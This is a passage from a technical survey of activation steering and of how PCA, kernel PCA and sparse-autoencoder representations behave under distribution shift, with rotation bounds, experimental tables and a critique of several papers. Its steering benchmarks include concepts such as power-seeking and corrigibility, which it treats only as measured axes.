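The main experiments used two small models, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini-Instruct. For four behaviours, the models chose between two answers, and the score was the largest increase in the probability of the answer showing the behaviour. For four style traits, another language model rated open-ended responses from 0 to 100, and the score was the increase in that rating.

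| Concept | Llama, Curveball | Llama, linear | Phi, Curveball | Phi, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 47% | 16% | 14.9% | 2.9% |
| Wealth-seeking | 28% | 15% | 6.7% | 2.3% |
| Self-awareness | 24% | 14% | 25.4% | 0.6% |
| Corrigibility | 17% | 21% | 93.4% | 2.1% |
| Sadness | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |
| Excitement | 37.9 | 41.4 | 90 | 90 |
| Humour | 28.2 | 54.9 | 75 | 85 |
| Rudeness | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |

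Curveball scored higher than linear steering in 10 of the 16 comparisons, lower in five and the same in one. Its clearest success on Llama was power-seeking, at 47% against 16%. It scored slightly lower on corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, and much lower on rudeness, at 26.1 against 85.7. Raval and colleagues therefore overstate the results when they say in their abstract that the method "consistently outperforms" linear steering.

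The largest gain, on corrigibility in Phi, might reflect an unsuitable range of strengths for linear steering rather than curvature. Linear steering moved none of the four behaviours in Phi by more than 3%, but it raised the four style ratings by 61 to 90 points, so it clearly can influence the model. Comparing the methods at matched sizes of change in activation space would help to settle this. The scores also measure only the behaviour or trait, not whether the text stayed coherent, and coherence is a large part of the reason for keeping activations close to the data.

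Raval and colleagues attribute Curveball's gains to its ability to adapt to each activation. They report that the size of its step in activation space varies. For power-seeking, self-awareness and wealth-seeking, the three behaviours on which Curveball won on Llama, step size correlates with the distance between an activation and its partner in the contrasting pair (rank correlations of 0.38 to 0.54). The correlation is −0.42 for corrigibility and between 0.00 and 0.14 for the four traits. They suggest using this correlation to check which method to use. It fits their results reasonably well, but they proposed it after seeing those results.

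Their evidence that Curveball also adapts its *direction* is weaker. They take a very small step $\varepsilon$ and compute

$$g\big(e(x)+\varepsilon\hat{u}\big) - x.$$

This formula omits the residual. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the result approaches $g(e(x)) - x$, the reconstruction error, which does not depend on the steering step. The resulting clusters of directions may therefore be clusters of reconstruction errors. Subtracting $g(e(x))$ instead of $x$ would isolate the effect of the step.

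### Steering on unfamiliar prompts

The Curveball paper, including its appendices, reports no test on prompts from a different distribution. Raval and colleagues chose the kernel by its reconstruction error on the fitting data and on a held-out quarter of the same data set. They generated the training and evaluation examples for each concept with one pipeline. These splits show that the method works on new prompts similar to those used to fit it. They say that robust kernel learning needs large and diverse data sets, but they fitted each map on at most 2,000 activations.

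Judging from the formulas, a distribution shift could cause problems in two ways, depending on which inverse is used. The paper's appendix specifies ridge regression for the language models but describes Nadaraya–Watson as more stable for steering.

If the inverse is ridge regression with the same polynomial kernel, as in scikit-learn, a small steering step in the coordinates can change the activation by a very large amount. With degree $q$, the coordinates of an activation at a large distance $t$ from the mean grow as fast as $t^q$. The inverse is also a polynomial of degree $q$ in the coordinates, so the change caused by a small step can grow as fast as $t^{q(q-1)}$. For very distant activations, doubling the distance could multiply this change by 4 at degree two and by 64 at degree three. The residual doesn't prevent this, because it cancels only the error at the starting point.

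With Nadaraya–Watson, a step in the coordinates can leave the activation almost unchanged. Moving the coordinates by $\alpha\hat{u}$ multiplies each weight $w_i$ by $\exp(\alpha\,\hat{u}\cdot z_i/\sigma^2)$, apart from a common factor that cancels. If the new activation's coordinates are far from those of the sample, one fitting point usually has nearly all the weight both before and after the step. The two reconstructions are then almost the same, and so are the steered and original activations.

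Linear steering adds the same vector to familiar and unfamiliar activations. That vector may have the wrong effect on new prompts, but its size is predictable. A simple test would be to fit both methods on the two-choice questions about power-seeking, steer the model on open-ended requests about the same subject, and record the size of each step and the change in behaviour.

### Curves in activation space

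Fitting the curve directly in activation space avoids the pre-image problem, because every point on the curve is already a vector that the model can accept. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) takes this approach with questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. The paper averages the activations for each value, fits a curve through the averages, and steers from one value to another through 50 points along the curve. The model's output probabilities then stay close to the path that its normal outputs trace. Steering in a straight line takes them far from that path.

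The same paper runs the experiment in reverse by choosing a path through the output probabilities and searching for activations that produce it. The activations it finds follow the fitted curve. This is better evidence that the curve matters for the model's outputs than a plot of activations would be, because the search selects activations by the outputs they produce.

*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) finds a similar difference when a language model's predictions form a normal distribution over numbers. Steering in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards one of 700 made the predictions too spread out by the time their mean reached 500. Steering along the curve kept them close to the intended distribution.

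These methods need more prior knowledge than kernel PCA. According to *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026), existing ones require labelled averages and a known order, such as a cycle or a sequence. Days and numbers have such an order, but power-seeking has no obvious one. The paper's method instead trains an encoder so that distances between activations reflect differences in the model's outputs, without needing a label for each prompt or a specified shape. On four arithmetic tasks, the method reliably steered the model to the target answer, but its paths were more natural than those of other methods only when there were few possible answers.

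## Whether the components move when the data shift

Steering methods and compressed maps both derive their directions from one sample of activations. If activations from other text vary most in different directions, refitting on that text gives different components. How far the components move depends on how much the data have changed and on the *eigengap*, the difference between the smallest eigenvalue kept and the largest one dropped.

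### How a shift turns a component

Let $x$ be an activation vector minus the mean of the fitting data. The second-moment matrix $M = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$ contains the average product of each pair of entries of $x$. On the fitting data, the eigenvectors of $M$ are the principal components, and its eigenvalues are the variances along them.

Suppose the activations have two entries with variances 2 and 1 and no correlation, so the leading component lies along the first axis. In the new data the variances are the same, but the entries have become correlated:

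$$M_{\text{ID}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_{\text{OOD}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

For a matrix with diagonal entries $a > c$ and off-diagonal entry $b$, the leading eigenvector makes an angle $\theta$ with the first axis, where $\tan 2\theta = 2b/(a-c)$. Here the component turns by 22.5 degrees. If the old variances had been 1.1 and 1, the same added term would have turned it by about 42 degrees.

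The eigengap is 1 in one case and 0.1 in the other. As the leading component turns away from the first axis, it captures less of that axis's larger variance but more of the new correlation, whose contribution peaks at 45 degrees. With variances of 1.1 and 1, turning loses almost no variance, so the component turns nearly 45 degrees. Components can also switch order without any correlation. If the variances change from 1.1 and 1 to 1 and 1.1, the leading component turns by 90 degrees.

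The kept components can rotate without changing the subspace they span. If we add a third entry with variance 0.1, uncorrelated with the others, and keep two components, the correlation between the first two entries, whose old variances were 1.1 and 1, still turns both components by 42 degrees, but within the same plane. The reconstructions therefore don't change, but each new coordinate is a mix of the two old ones.

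A change in the mean can move the components too, if the data are still centered on the old mean. Suppose the variances along the two axes stay at 2 and 1, but the mean activation moves two units along the second axis. The second moments about the old mean become 2 and 5, so the leading direction turns by 90 degrees. An ordinary PCA refit subtracts the new mean and would find the old component again.

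### Bounds on the rotation and its cost

Lim and colleagues prove two bounds for any number of dimensions. They measure second moments from the origin, so a moved mean counts as part of the shift. Let $\Pi = UU^\top$ be the matrix that projects activations onto the top $r$ eigenvectors. The distance between the old and new subspaces is

$$\Delta = \|\Pi_{\text{OOD}}-\Pi_{\text{ID}}\|_F = \sqrt{2\sum_{i=1}^r \sin^2\theta_i},$$

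where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries and the $\theta_i$ are the principal angles between the subspaces. If $r$ is at most half of $d$, the distance can be anything from 0 to $\sqrt{2r}$, which means that the subspaces are perpendicular. With $\gamma_{\text{ID}}$ as the eigengap on the old data, the bound on the rotation is

$$\Delta \le \frac{2}{\gamma_{\text{ID}}}\,\|M_{\text{OOD}}-M_{\text{ID}}\|_F.$$

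The proof compares how much squared length each subspace keeps. On the old data, the new subspace keeps less than the old one by at least $\gamma_{\text{ID}}\Delta^2/2$. On the new data, it keeps at least as much as the old one. The difference between the two matrices must make up the shortfall, so $\gamma_{\text{ID}}\Delta^2/2$ is at most $\Delta\,\|M_{\text{OOD}}-M_{\text{ID}}\|_F$. Dividing by $\Delta$ gives the bound.

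The classical Davis–Kahan theorem requires a gap between the eigenvalues of one matrix and those of the other, which nobody can check before the new data arrive. In *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014) need only a gap between the eigenvalues of one matrix. They also show that the factor of 2 in their version cannot be smaller. In a two-dimensional case of their example, the variances change from 3 and 1 to 1.99 and 2. Each variance changes by about half the original gap, but the leading component turns by 90 degrees.

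At rank one, no distance can exceed $\sqrt2$, or about 1.41:

| Old variances | Added off-diagonal term | Angle | Distance | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 0.1 | 5.7° | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.5 | 22.5° | 0.54 | 1.41 |
| 1.1 and 1 | 0.1 | 31.7° | 0.74 | 2.83 |
| 1.1 and 1 | 0.5 | 42.1° | 0.95 | 14.1 |

The bound is vacuous once it reaches $\sqrt{2r}$, which happens when the shift is at least $\sqrt{r/2}$ times the eigengap. The shift is smaller than that only in the top row of the table.

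Real activations are likely to be worse, because their smaller eigenvalues tend to be close together. If the $k$-th eigenvalue is $1/k$ in 768 dimensions, the eigengap at rank 64 is 0.00024, and the bound becomes vacuous once the shift exceeds about 0.1% of the size of $M_{\text{ID}}$. A vacuous bound doesn't imply that the components rotate. For example, if every activation doubles in length, $M$ quadruples but no component moves.

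The other bound concerns the cost of keeping the old subspace. Let $\mathcal{L}(\Pi)$ be the mean squared error of projecting the new activations with $\Pi$, and let $\gamma_{\text{OOD}}$ and $\lambda_1 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$ be the eigengap and eigenvalues of $M_{\text{OOD}}$. Then

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{OOD}}}{2}\,\Delta^2 \;\le\; \mathcal{L}(\Pi_{\text{ID}})-\mathcal{L}(\Pi_{\text{OOD}}) \;\le\; \frac{\lambda_1-\lambda_d}{2}\,\Delta^2.$$

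In two dimensions the two sides are equal, so the excess loss is proportional to the squared rotation. With old variances of 2 and 1 and an added term of 0.5, the frozen component loses 1.00 of the total variance of 3, and a refitted one would lose 0.79. With old variances of 1.1 and 1 and the same added term, the frozen component loses 1.00 of the total of 2.1, and a refitted one would lose 0.55.

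Lim and colleagues conclude that controlling the distance is equivalent to controlling the excess loss. In higher dimensions this holds only up to a factor of $(\lambda_1-\lambda_d)/\gamma_{\text{OOD}}$, which is over 4,000 for the eigenvalues $1/k$ at rank 64. A large rotation can also add little loss. When variances of 1.1 and 1 swap, the old and new coordinates are orthogonal, but the excess loss is only 0.1 out of a total variance of 2.1.

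### How far real activations rotate

Lim and colleagues measured the rotation at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small and layer 15 of Pythia-1.4B, both small language models. They compared text like the models' training data with three other sources: web text newer than each model's training data, financial filings, and prompts designed to provoke false answers. Their distances $\Delta$ between subspaces of rank $r=64$ convert to an overlap of $1-\Delta^2/2r$, which is 100% for identical subspaces and averages $r/d$ for random subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space.

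| Model and site | Newer web text | Financial filings | Prompts provoking false answers | Random subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, feedforward output | 75% | 25% | 25% | 8% |
| GPT-2 Small, residual stream | 82% | 17% | 17% | 8% |
| Pythia-1.4B, feedforward output | 54% | 9% | 14% | 3% |
| Pythia-1.4B, residual stream | 54% | 8% | 10% | 3% |

The rotations are very large for financial filings and for the adversarial prompts. Refitting PCA on the filings would give a mostly different set of 64 directions. But the overlap weights all 64 equally, so it could be low even if the few that explain the most variance had stayed in place.

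Sampling error alone keeps the overlap between two samples of the same text below 100%, so measuring that overlap would be a useful control. Without it, the figures for newer web text are hard to interpret. The contrast between newer web text and the other two sources is much more convincing.

Lim and colleagues also compared these subspaces with dictionaries trained on the old data. Some of the dictionaries came from *transcoders*, which resemble sparse autoencoders but take the input of a feedforward block and reconstruct its output. On GPT-2, the leading 64 directions of the transcoder's dictionary overlapped the old activations' subspace by 73% and the financial filings' subspace by 25%. For the sparse autoencoder, the overlaps were 26% and 6%. Its dictionary was badly aligned with the leading directions even before the shift, so rotation can explain only part of the mismatch.

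### The rotation bound for kernel PCA

In kernel PCA, an operator on kernel space, $C = \mathbb{E}[\phi(x)\phi(x)^\top]$, takes the place of the second-moment matrix. It can have infinitely many entries, but the distance between two such operators needs only kernel values, because the inner product of $\phi(x)\phi(x)^\top$ and $\phi(y)\phi(y)^\top$ is $k(x,y)^2$. Draw $x$ and $x'$ independently from the old data $P$, and $y$ and $y'$ from the new data $Q$. Expanding the squared distance gives

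$$\|C_P-C_Q\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')^2 + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')^2 - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y)^2.$$

The right-hand side is the squared *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) under the kernel $k^2$, which is the squared distance between the averages of the two data sets after their points are mapped into the kernel space of $k^2$. *The Representation Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Hoyos-Osorio and Sánchez-Giraldo, 2023) states this identity for uncentred operators. With the linear kernel, the squared MMD reduces to $\|M_{\text{OOD}}-M_{\text{ID}}\|_F^2$.

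The proof of the rotation bound uses only inner products and eigenvalues, so it carries over to kernel space:

$$\Delta \le \frac{2}{\gamma}\,\text{MMD}_{k^2}(P,Q),$$

where $\gamma$ is now the eigengap of the old operator $C_P$. To match kernel PCA, replace $k$ with the kernel centred on the fitting sample, which measures both data sets from the old mean. The eigengap can then come from the centred kernel matrix, with its eigenvalues divided by $n$.

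The MMD is easy to estimate from the average squared kernel values over pairs of old activations, pairs of new ones and mixed pairs, leaving out each activation's pair with itself. This needs no labels and no eigenvectors of the new data. A researcher usually has many more old activations than new ones. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) analyses this situation. Randomly reassigning activations to the two groups shows how large the estimate gets by chance.

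The kernel determines which shifts the MMD detects. With a Gaussian kernel, the MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so it also detects shifts that don't change the retained components. With a linear kernel, it is zero whenever the second moments agree.

Suppose we fit kernel PCA to points spread evenly around a circle of radius 1 and keep two components, which are $\cos\theta$ and $\sin\theta$ for each kernel below. In the new data, the density is proportional to $1+\tfrac12\cos\theta$, so points are three times as common at $\theta=0$ as on the opposite side, at $\theta=\pi$. No two points on the circle are more than 2 apart.

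| Kernel | Eigengap | MMD under the squared centred kernel | Bound | Distance | Both angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x\cdot y$ (linear) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0° |
| $(x\cdot y+1)^2$ | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 9° |
| Gaussian, σ = 1 | 0.158 | 0.052 | 0.66 | 0.31 | 9° |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.25 | 0.009 | 0.079 | 18 | 1.51 | 49° |

Linear PCA is unaffected because this change in sampling leaves the second moments unchanged. With the narrow Gaussian kernel, the components rotate by 49 degrees because the eigenvalues are nearly equal. A user choosing a kernel width can see this small eigengap in the fitting sample, before any new data arrive. The kernel bound does not appear to have been tested directly on a network's activations, so for real models it is only a prediction.

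### Sampling error in kernel eigenspaces

Even without a shift, a finite sample gives slightly wrong components. For a kernel with $k(x,x)=1$, such as the Gaussian, and $n$ independent activations, the expected squared distance between the sample operator and the true one is at most $1/n$, regardless of the activations' length. Treating an error of $1/\sqrt n$ as the shift in the rotation bound gives $\Delta \le 2/(\gamma\sqrt n)$. In the circle example, this bound is informative above about 40 points for a Gaussian kernel of width 1, but only above about 12,400 for width 0.25.

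In *On the Convergence of Eigenspaces in Kernel Principal Component Analysis*, Zwald and Blanchard (2005) prove a bound of this kind for the eigenspaces. The bound depends on the spacing between eigenvalues but not on how many components the user keeps. *Statistical Properties of Kernel Principal Component Analysis*, which they wrote with Bousquet, bounds the reconstruction error instead and accounts for estimating the mean in kernel space from the same sample.

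*The Kernel Trick for Nonlinear Factor Modeling* (2021) warns that the components can change even when the eigenvalues don't. If two components have variances of 1.1 and 1 and those variances swap, the sorted eigenvalues stay the same, but each component is perpendicular to the one it replaces in the ranking. A plot of the eigenvalues therefore can't replace a comparison of the subspaces.

*Perturbation bounds for eigenspaces under a relative gap condition* (2018) gives sharper results for sampling error by measuring the error in each direction relative to the variance there. This suits sampling noise, which is smaller in directions with less variance. A distribution shift may not follow this pattern, since new text can add a lot of variance in a direction that had almost none.

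Most of these results assume independent samples. Tokens from one document are not independent, so 2,000 activations from ten documents may carry much less information than 2,000 that each come from a different document. *Kernel Autocovariance Operators of Stationary Processes* (2020) proves that kernel PCA still converges for some kinds of dependent data, provided the process that generates them does not change over time, a condition that distribution shift violates.

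### Rotating and refitting a dictionary

If rotation causes the damage, rotating the dictionary back should repair it. Lim and colleagues' *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer* (GAE) does this in two steps, using about 2,000 unlabelled activations from the new data.

The rotation step takes the dictionary's $r$ leading directions $U_{\text{dec}}$ and the new activations' $r$ leading directions $U_{\text{OOD}}$, and replaces the dictionary $W$ with

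$$\widetilde{W} = U_{\text{OOD}}\,T\,U_{\text{dec}}^\top W.$$

Many orthogonal matrices $T$ align the two subspaces. GAE uses the one that keeps $\widetilde W$ closest to $W$, found with a single matrix decomposition. This step discards anything in the old dictionary outside its $r$ leading directions.

The refitting step keeps the encoder fixed, so each activation has the same latents as before. It then finds the decoder that best reconstructs the new activations from those latents, with two penalties that hold the decoder near $\widetilde W$ and inside the new subspace. This problem is a form of ridge regression and has an exact solution. The whole procedure takes 0.5 seconds for GPT-2 and 2.9 seconds for Pythia, not counting the search for good settings. Retraining on 100 million tokens takes about 39 minutes for GPT-2 and four hours for Pythia.

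Lim and colleagues compared GAE with the frozen dictionary and five alternatives: training the original dictionary with extra weight on rare examples, fine-tuning it on new data, retraining it from scratch, adding a second autoencoder for the part it misses, and retraining it on text the model generated.

Their main faithfulness score, normalized comprehensiveness, tests whether the most important latents drive the output. To compute it, they replace the activation with its reconstruction, delete the 32 most important latents, and divide the drop in the target word's score by the change from deleting every latent. They also report how much the model's prediction loss changes when the reconstruction replaces the activation. For each measure, the table gives the best of the five alternatives.

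| Dictionary and new data | Faithfulness: frozen | Best alternative | GAE | Change in loss: frozen | Best alternative | GAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 transcoder, newer web text | 1.017 | 1.476 | 1.494 | 0.0281 | 0.0172 | 0.0167 |
| GPT-2 transcoder, filings | 1.025 | 1.542 | 1.618 | 0.0201 | 0.0015 | 0.0009 |
| GPT-2 transcoder, adversarial prompts | 0.737 | 0.921 | 0.963 | 0.0473 | 0.0105 | 0.0014 |
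| Pythia transcoder, newer web text | 1.091 | 1.315 | 1.354 | 0.0278 | 0.0264 | 0.0269 |
| Pythia transcoder, filings | 0.828 | 1.297 | 1.652 | 0.0300 | 0.0282 | 0.0230 |
| Pythia transcoder, adversarial prompts | 1.021 | 1.530 | 1.693 | 0.0354 | 0.0280 | 0.0276 |
| GPT-2 autoencoder, newer web text | 0.796 | 0.856 | 0.871 | 0.0185 | 0.0015 | 0.0011 |
| GPT-2 autoencoder, filings | 0.667 | 0.797 | 0.809 | 0.0089 | 0.0065 | 0.0037 |
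| GPT-2 autoencoder, adversarial prompts | 1.134 | 1.276 | 1.303 | 0.0406 | 0.0218 | 0.0017 |
| Pythia autoencoder, newer web text | 1.536 | 1.681 | 1.677 | 0.0216 | 0.0211 | 0.0207 |
| Pythia autoencoder, filings | 1.690 | 1.848 | 1.946 | 0.0170 | 0.0131 | 0.0098 |
| Pythia autoencoder, adversarial prompts | 1.425 | 1.880 | 1.885 | 0.0252 | 0.0166 | 0.0163 |

GAE, which takes seconds, beats every alternative on faithfulness in 11 of the 12 settings and on prediction loss in 11. On a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B, faithfulness rose only from 0.789 to 0.794.

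A faithfulness score of 1.946 means that deleting 32 latents lowered the target word's score almost twice as much as deleting all of them, so the remaining latents must have been lowering that word's score. It is doubtful that such an explanation is more faithful than one with a score of 1. Lim and colleagues also chose GAE's settings separately for each data source, using the same measures on held-out prompts, and used one random seed throughout, so small differences such as 1.885 against 1.880 mean little.

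The most informative experiment separates the two steps using the GPT-2 transcoder and the adversarial prompts. It uses rank 32, for which the largest possible distance is 8.

| Version | Distance to the new subspace | Faithfulness | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 7.63 | 0.74 | 0.0473 |
| Rotation only | 0 | 0.44 | – |
| Refit only | 5.88 | 0.85 | 0.0058 |
| Both | 1.59 | 0.96 | 0.0014 |

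Rotation alone removed all the misalignment but made the explanation much less faithful. Refitting alone improved faithfulness even though most of the misalignment remained. The distance between subspaces therefore does not determine faithfulness, although rotating before refitting does improve the result. For sparse autoencoders, by contrast, Lim and colleagues used only the rotation in four of the six settings, including all three for GPT-2, at ranks of 512 or 1,024. With that many directions, the rotation preserves most of the dictionary.

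Some of GAE's benefit does not depend on distribution shift. On unseen text from the original training corpus, it raised the GPT-2 transcoder's faithfulness from 1.011 to 1.109, a gain about a fifth as large as the one on newer web text. For the Pythia autoencoder, the gain without a shift was half the gain on newer web text. Lim and colleagues attribute the gains without a shift to structure specific to each sample of activations.

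Plain PCA fitted to the new activations did fairly well on the adversarial prompts. In GPT-2 it scored 0.910 for faithfulness, against 0.737 for the frozen transcoder and 0.963 for GAE. But its reconstructions changed the prediction loss by 0.0808, more than the frozen transcoder's did. Lim and colleagues call the comparison approximate, because PCA uses dense coordinates rather than a few active latents.

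### The same latents with different effects

A latent's effect on the output can change even when the encoder is kept fixed. In one case study, Lim and colleagues took a prompt for which the next word is "American" and three latents that were active on it. To estimate how strongly each latent pushes the model towards a given word, they multiplied the latent's strength by the match between its decoder direction and the output weights for that word. With the frozen decoder, the three latents together favoured unrelated words over nationalities (a score of −0.55), but with the adapted decoder they favoured nationalities (+1.39).

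This is a clear case of identical activations having opposite effects. The paper presents it as a success for GAE, and it may be one, though a related example in the appendix uses latents selected by their effect under GAE, which would favour the method.

A broader check is more reassuring. It tested three latents for each of three groups of words (nationalities, first names and professions), selected using only the frozen dictionary and old data. On new prompts, the direction of a latent's effect stayed the same in 93% to 96% of cases, and the correlation between old and new effects was 0.86 to 0.93. The check covers at most nine of the 24,576 latents, and these were chosen because they already had a clear effect.

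The check also does not show whether a latent still responds to the same property of the input. If a latent for praise in film reviews also responds to the phrase "strong growth" in financial filings, the refit will move its direction towards whatever best reconstructs the filings. The better reconstruction would then hide the fact that the label "praise" is wrong for the filings.

### Dimensionality as a warning sign

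Some evidence suggests that researchers can anticipate trouble from activations on the old data alone, by measuring how many dimensions they fill. For *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers of several designs on ten classes of photograph. According to their conference poster, they varied the learning rate, regularisation, optimiser and random seed, and every network scored between 88% and 95% on new photographs of the same classes. They then froze each network and trained a linear classifier on its last hidden layer to recognise classes the network had never seen.

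Their measure of dimension depends on how easily a flat boundary separates the classes. Project the activations onto a random subspace, and let $N_{\text{crit}}$ be the smallest number of dimensions in which the classes remain separable at least half the time. For $P$ classes,

$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P\,D}{\Psi\,(1+R^{-2})},$$

where $D$ is the effective dimension of the classes, $R$ their effective radius and $\Psi$ a "utility" between 0 and 1. Unlike the participation ratio, $D$ gives more weight to the points that matter most for separating the classes.

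Networks with a lower effective dimension on the old classes did worse on the new ones. Across five network designs, accuracy on the new classes had a correlation of 0.68 to 0.95 with dimension, but only 0.12 to 0.76 with accuracy on the old data. Chou and colleagues suggest that the weaker networks had specialised too far. Squeezing each class into a few dimensions makes the old classes easy to separate, but it can discard details needed to distinguish other classes.

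Earlier findings conflict. Chou and colleagues cite work by Ansuini and colleagues in which a *low* intrinsic dimension in the last layers accompanied higher accuracy on familiar classes. They also cite Galanti and colleagues, who found that the tight compression of classes can carry over to new ones if the network trains on enough classes, so ten classes may have been too few.

Their test on 20 publicly available network designs trained on ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, counts against that explanation. Each design has an older and a newer set of weights, and the newer set is always more accurate on ImageNet. In one network, RegNet X 1.6GF, ImageNet accuracy rose from 77.0% to 79.7% with the newer weights, but the effective dimension fell from 11.4 to 9.2 and accuracy at recognising aircraft fell from 40.4% to 23.0%.

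Chou and colleagues report that selecting weights by dimension and utility gave the better set 73.02% of the time across nine other data sets, compared with 37.22% when selecting by ImageNet accuracy. The two percentages may not cover the same comparisons. Twenty designs and nine data sets give 180 comparisons, and 67 of 180 is 37.22%, but no whole number out of 180 gives 73.02%. Even so, ImageNet accuracy was clearly a poor guide to which weights were better on the other data sets.

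These experiments cover only image classifiers and only new classes. They compare networks with one another, so they can't identify which inputs a particular network will get wrong. They also retrain the final classifier on the new data, which is an easier test than reusing a frozen map or probe.

Low-dimensional activations can even make the components look more stable. If a classifier shrinks each of ten classes to a single point, the activations occupy at most nine dimensions. When all nine have substantial variance, the gap between the ninth and tenth eigenvalues is large, and the rotation bound guarantees that a small shift hardly moves the nine components. But if dogs are one class, the activations no longer differ between breeds, and rotating the components cannot recover that difference.

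## Whether features keep their meaning and usefulness under shift

A subspace can stay the same while the coordinates within it stop tracking what they used to. Testing whether a coordinate keeps its meaning requires new data, and most such tests concern sparse autoencoders. Work on kernel PCA under distribution shift tends to have a different aim. For example, *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses it to detect unfamiliar inputs, and *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) compares it with other detectors. None of the experiments below tests kernel PCA, UMAP or a nonlinear autoencoder.

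Some of the results should still apply to kernel PCA. If two properties always coincide in the fitting data, no method can tell them apart from those data alone, so any coordinate may track the wrong one. Other failures come from how a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary, and kernel PCA avoids these because it solves an eigenvalue problem instead.

Kernel PCA also has a weakness that linear methods lack. Suppose activations have two entries, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either 1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. With the kernel $(x\cdot y)^2$, the only component is proportional to $x_1x_2$, which shows whether the entries agree. If the first entry then rises by 1 in all new activations, the frozen coordinate becomes proportional to

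$$(x_1+1)\,x_2 = x_1x_2 + x_2.$$

Half of its variance now comes from the second entry alone, and its correlation with agreement drops from 1 to 0.71. The same change would only add a constant to a linear coordinate, which would still track its property perfectly.

### Compressed models on new inputs

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) ran the closest test for PCA in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small models on nested brackets of 20 types, where each closing bracket must match the most recent unmatched opening one. They then compressed part of each model and checked whether its predictions changed.

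An attention head computes a query vector for the current token and a key vector for each token it can read from. The inner products of the query with the keys determine how much information the head copies from each token. Friedman and colleagues collected the keys and queries from 1,000 training sequences and found their leading singular vectors, which are principal components computed without centring the data. They projected all keys and queries onto these vectors before computing the inner products.

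With only four dimensions, the compressed model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from training. On new patterns, the original model was still almost perfectly accurate, but the compressed one often disagreed with it. The leading directions seem to capture coarse distinctions, such as whether a bracket is at an odd or even depth, while unfamiliar patterns require finer ones. Refitting PCA on the new patterns might only partly help, because PCA can discard features that matter for those patterns but have little variance.

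Larger models trained on Java functions gave a similar result. Compression changed their predictions more in JavaScript, PHP and Go than in Java, although deeper nesting within Java made no visible difference. The effect was largest when the next character belonged to a word that had appeared earlier in the function. For one attention head, which appears to copy earlier text, keeping 16 of 64 dimensions preserved 75% of the original model's correct predictions of this kind in Java, but as few as 61% in an unseen language.

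Someone who studied only these compressed models would underestimate how well the originals generalise. A different simplification could lead them to overestimate it. When Friedman and colleagues forced the bracket model's second-layer head to read from a single token, which requires no data, the simplified model did slightly better than the original on deeply nested brackets.

### Probes on sparse latents

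Sparse autoencoder latents might survive a shift better, because a latent that tracks one concept should do so in any text. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on Gemma 2 9B, a Google language model. They trained one logistic regression on raw activations and another on the few latents whose average strength differed most between the two classes, using at most 1,024 labelled prompts for each.

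They then tested both on eight shifted data sets, using 300 examples from each. They changed the language of the text in three, and altered people's names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters in another three. The last two were published, harder versions of grammar and logical entailment tests. On average, the probes on raw activations generalised better than the probes on latents.

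In one of the failures, the task was to recognise sentences containing the phrase "living room". On English sentences, a single latent had an AUC of 0.99, which is the chance that it ranks a random sentence with the phrase above one without it. On French translations its AUC was 0.64, where guessing gives 0.5. With 300 examples the sampling error is only about 0.03, too small to explain the drop. The failure is easy to trace, because when Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent responded most to the English version and not at all to the French one.

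Most of the probes' drop in AUC under the shift came from latents that looked relevant to the task. To test whether irrelevant latents caused the drop, Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank eight latents per task by the relevance of their descriptions, then removed the lowest-ranked ones. This raised the AUC by 0.024 on the living-room task and by 0.052 on the entailment task, much less than the shift had lowered it.

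The living-room latent kept its meaning in one sense, because it tracked an English phrase both before and after the shift. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", failed because it was too broad, which no amount of English text could have shown.

Choosing the right latent is a separate difficulty. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) used 2,000 reading-comprehension questions to search Gemma 2 for latents that indicate whether a question can be answered from the information given. On held-out questions of the same kind, the best latents were right about 80% of the time, versus 90% for a linear probe on raw activations.

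The probe and the latents performed inconsistently on other kinds of questions. In a late layer, the probe and several latents could tell solvable equations from ones with an unknown variable, but both did much worse in an earlier layer. Some latents transferred well to questions about the ages of celebrities, where the probe did badly, but the latents did poorly on yes/no questions. Combining several latents improved accuracy on the original questions but did not beat the best single latent on the others.

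Heindrich and colleagues also searched for latents using the other data sets directly. They found good ones for the yes/no questions, the equations and the celebrities, even in the earlier layer, but these were not the latents they had selected with the reading-comprehension questions. The dictionary therefore contained features useful for the new data, but the old labels gave no way to find them. A user of kernel PCA who keeps the components that best predict a label in the old data could likewise miss components that are useful for new data.

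### New combinations of familiar features

A readout can fail even if every feature keeps its direction and its meaning. The three features described earlier, whose directions $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, provide an example. Suppose that in the old data feature 2 always occurs with either feature 1 or feature 3, at strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a linear probe has to detect whether $s_1$ exceeds 0.5.

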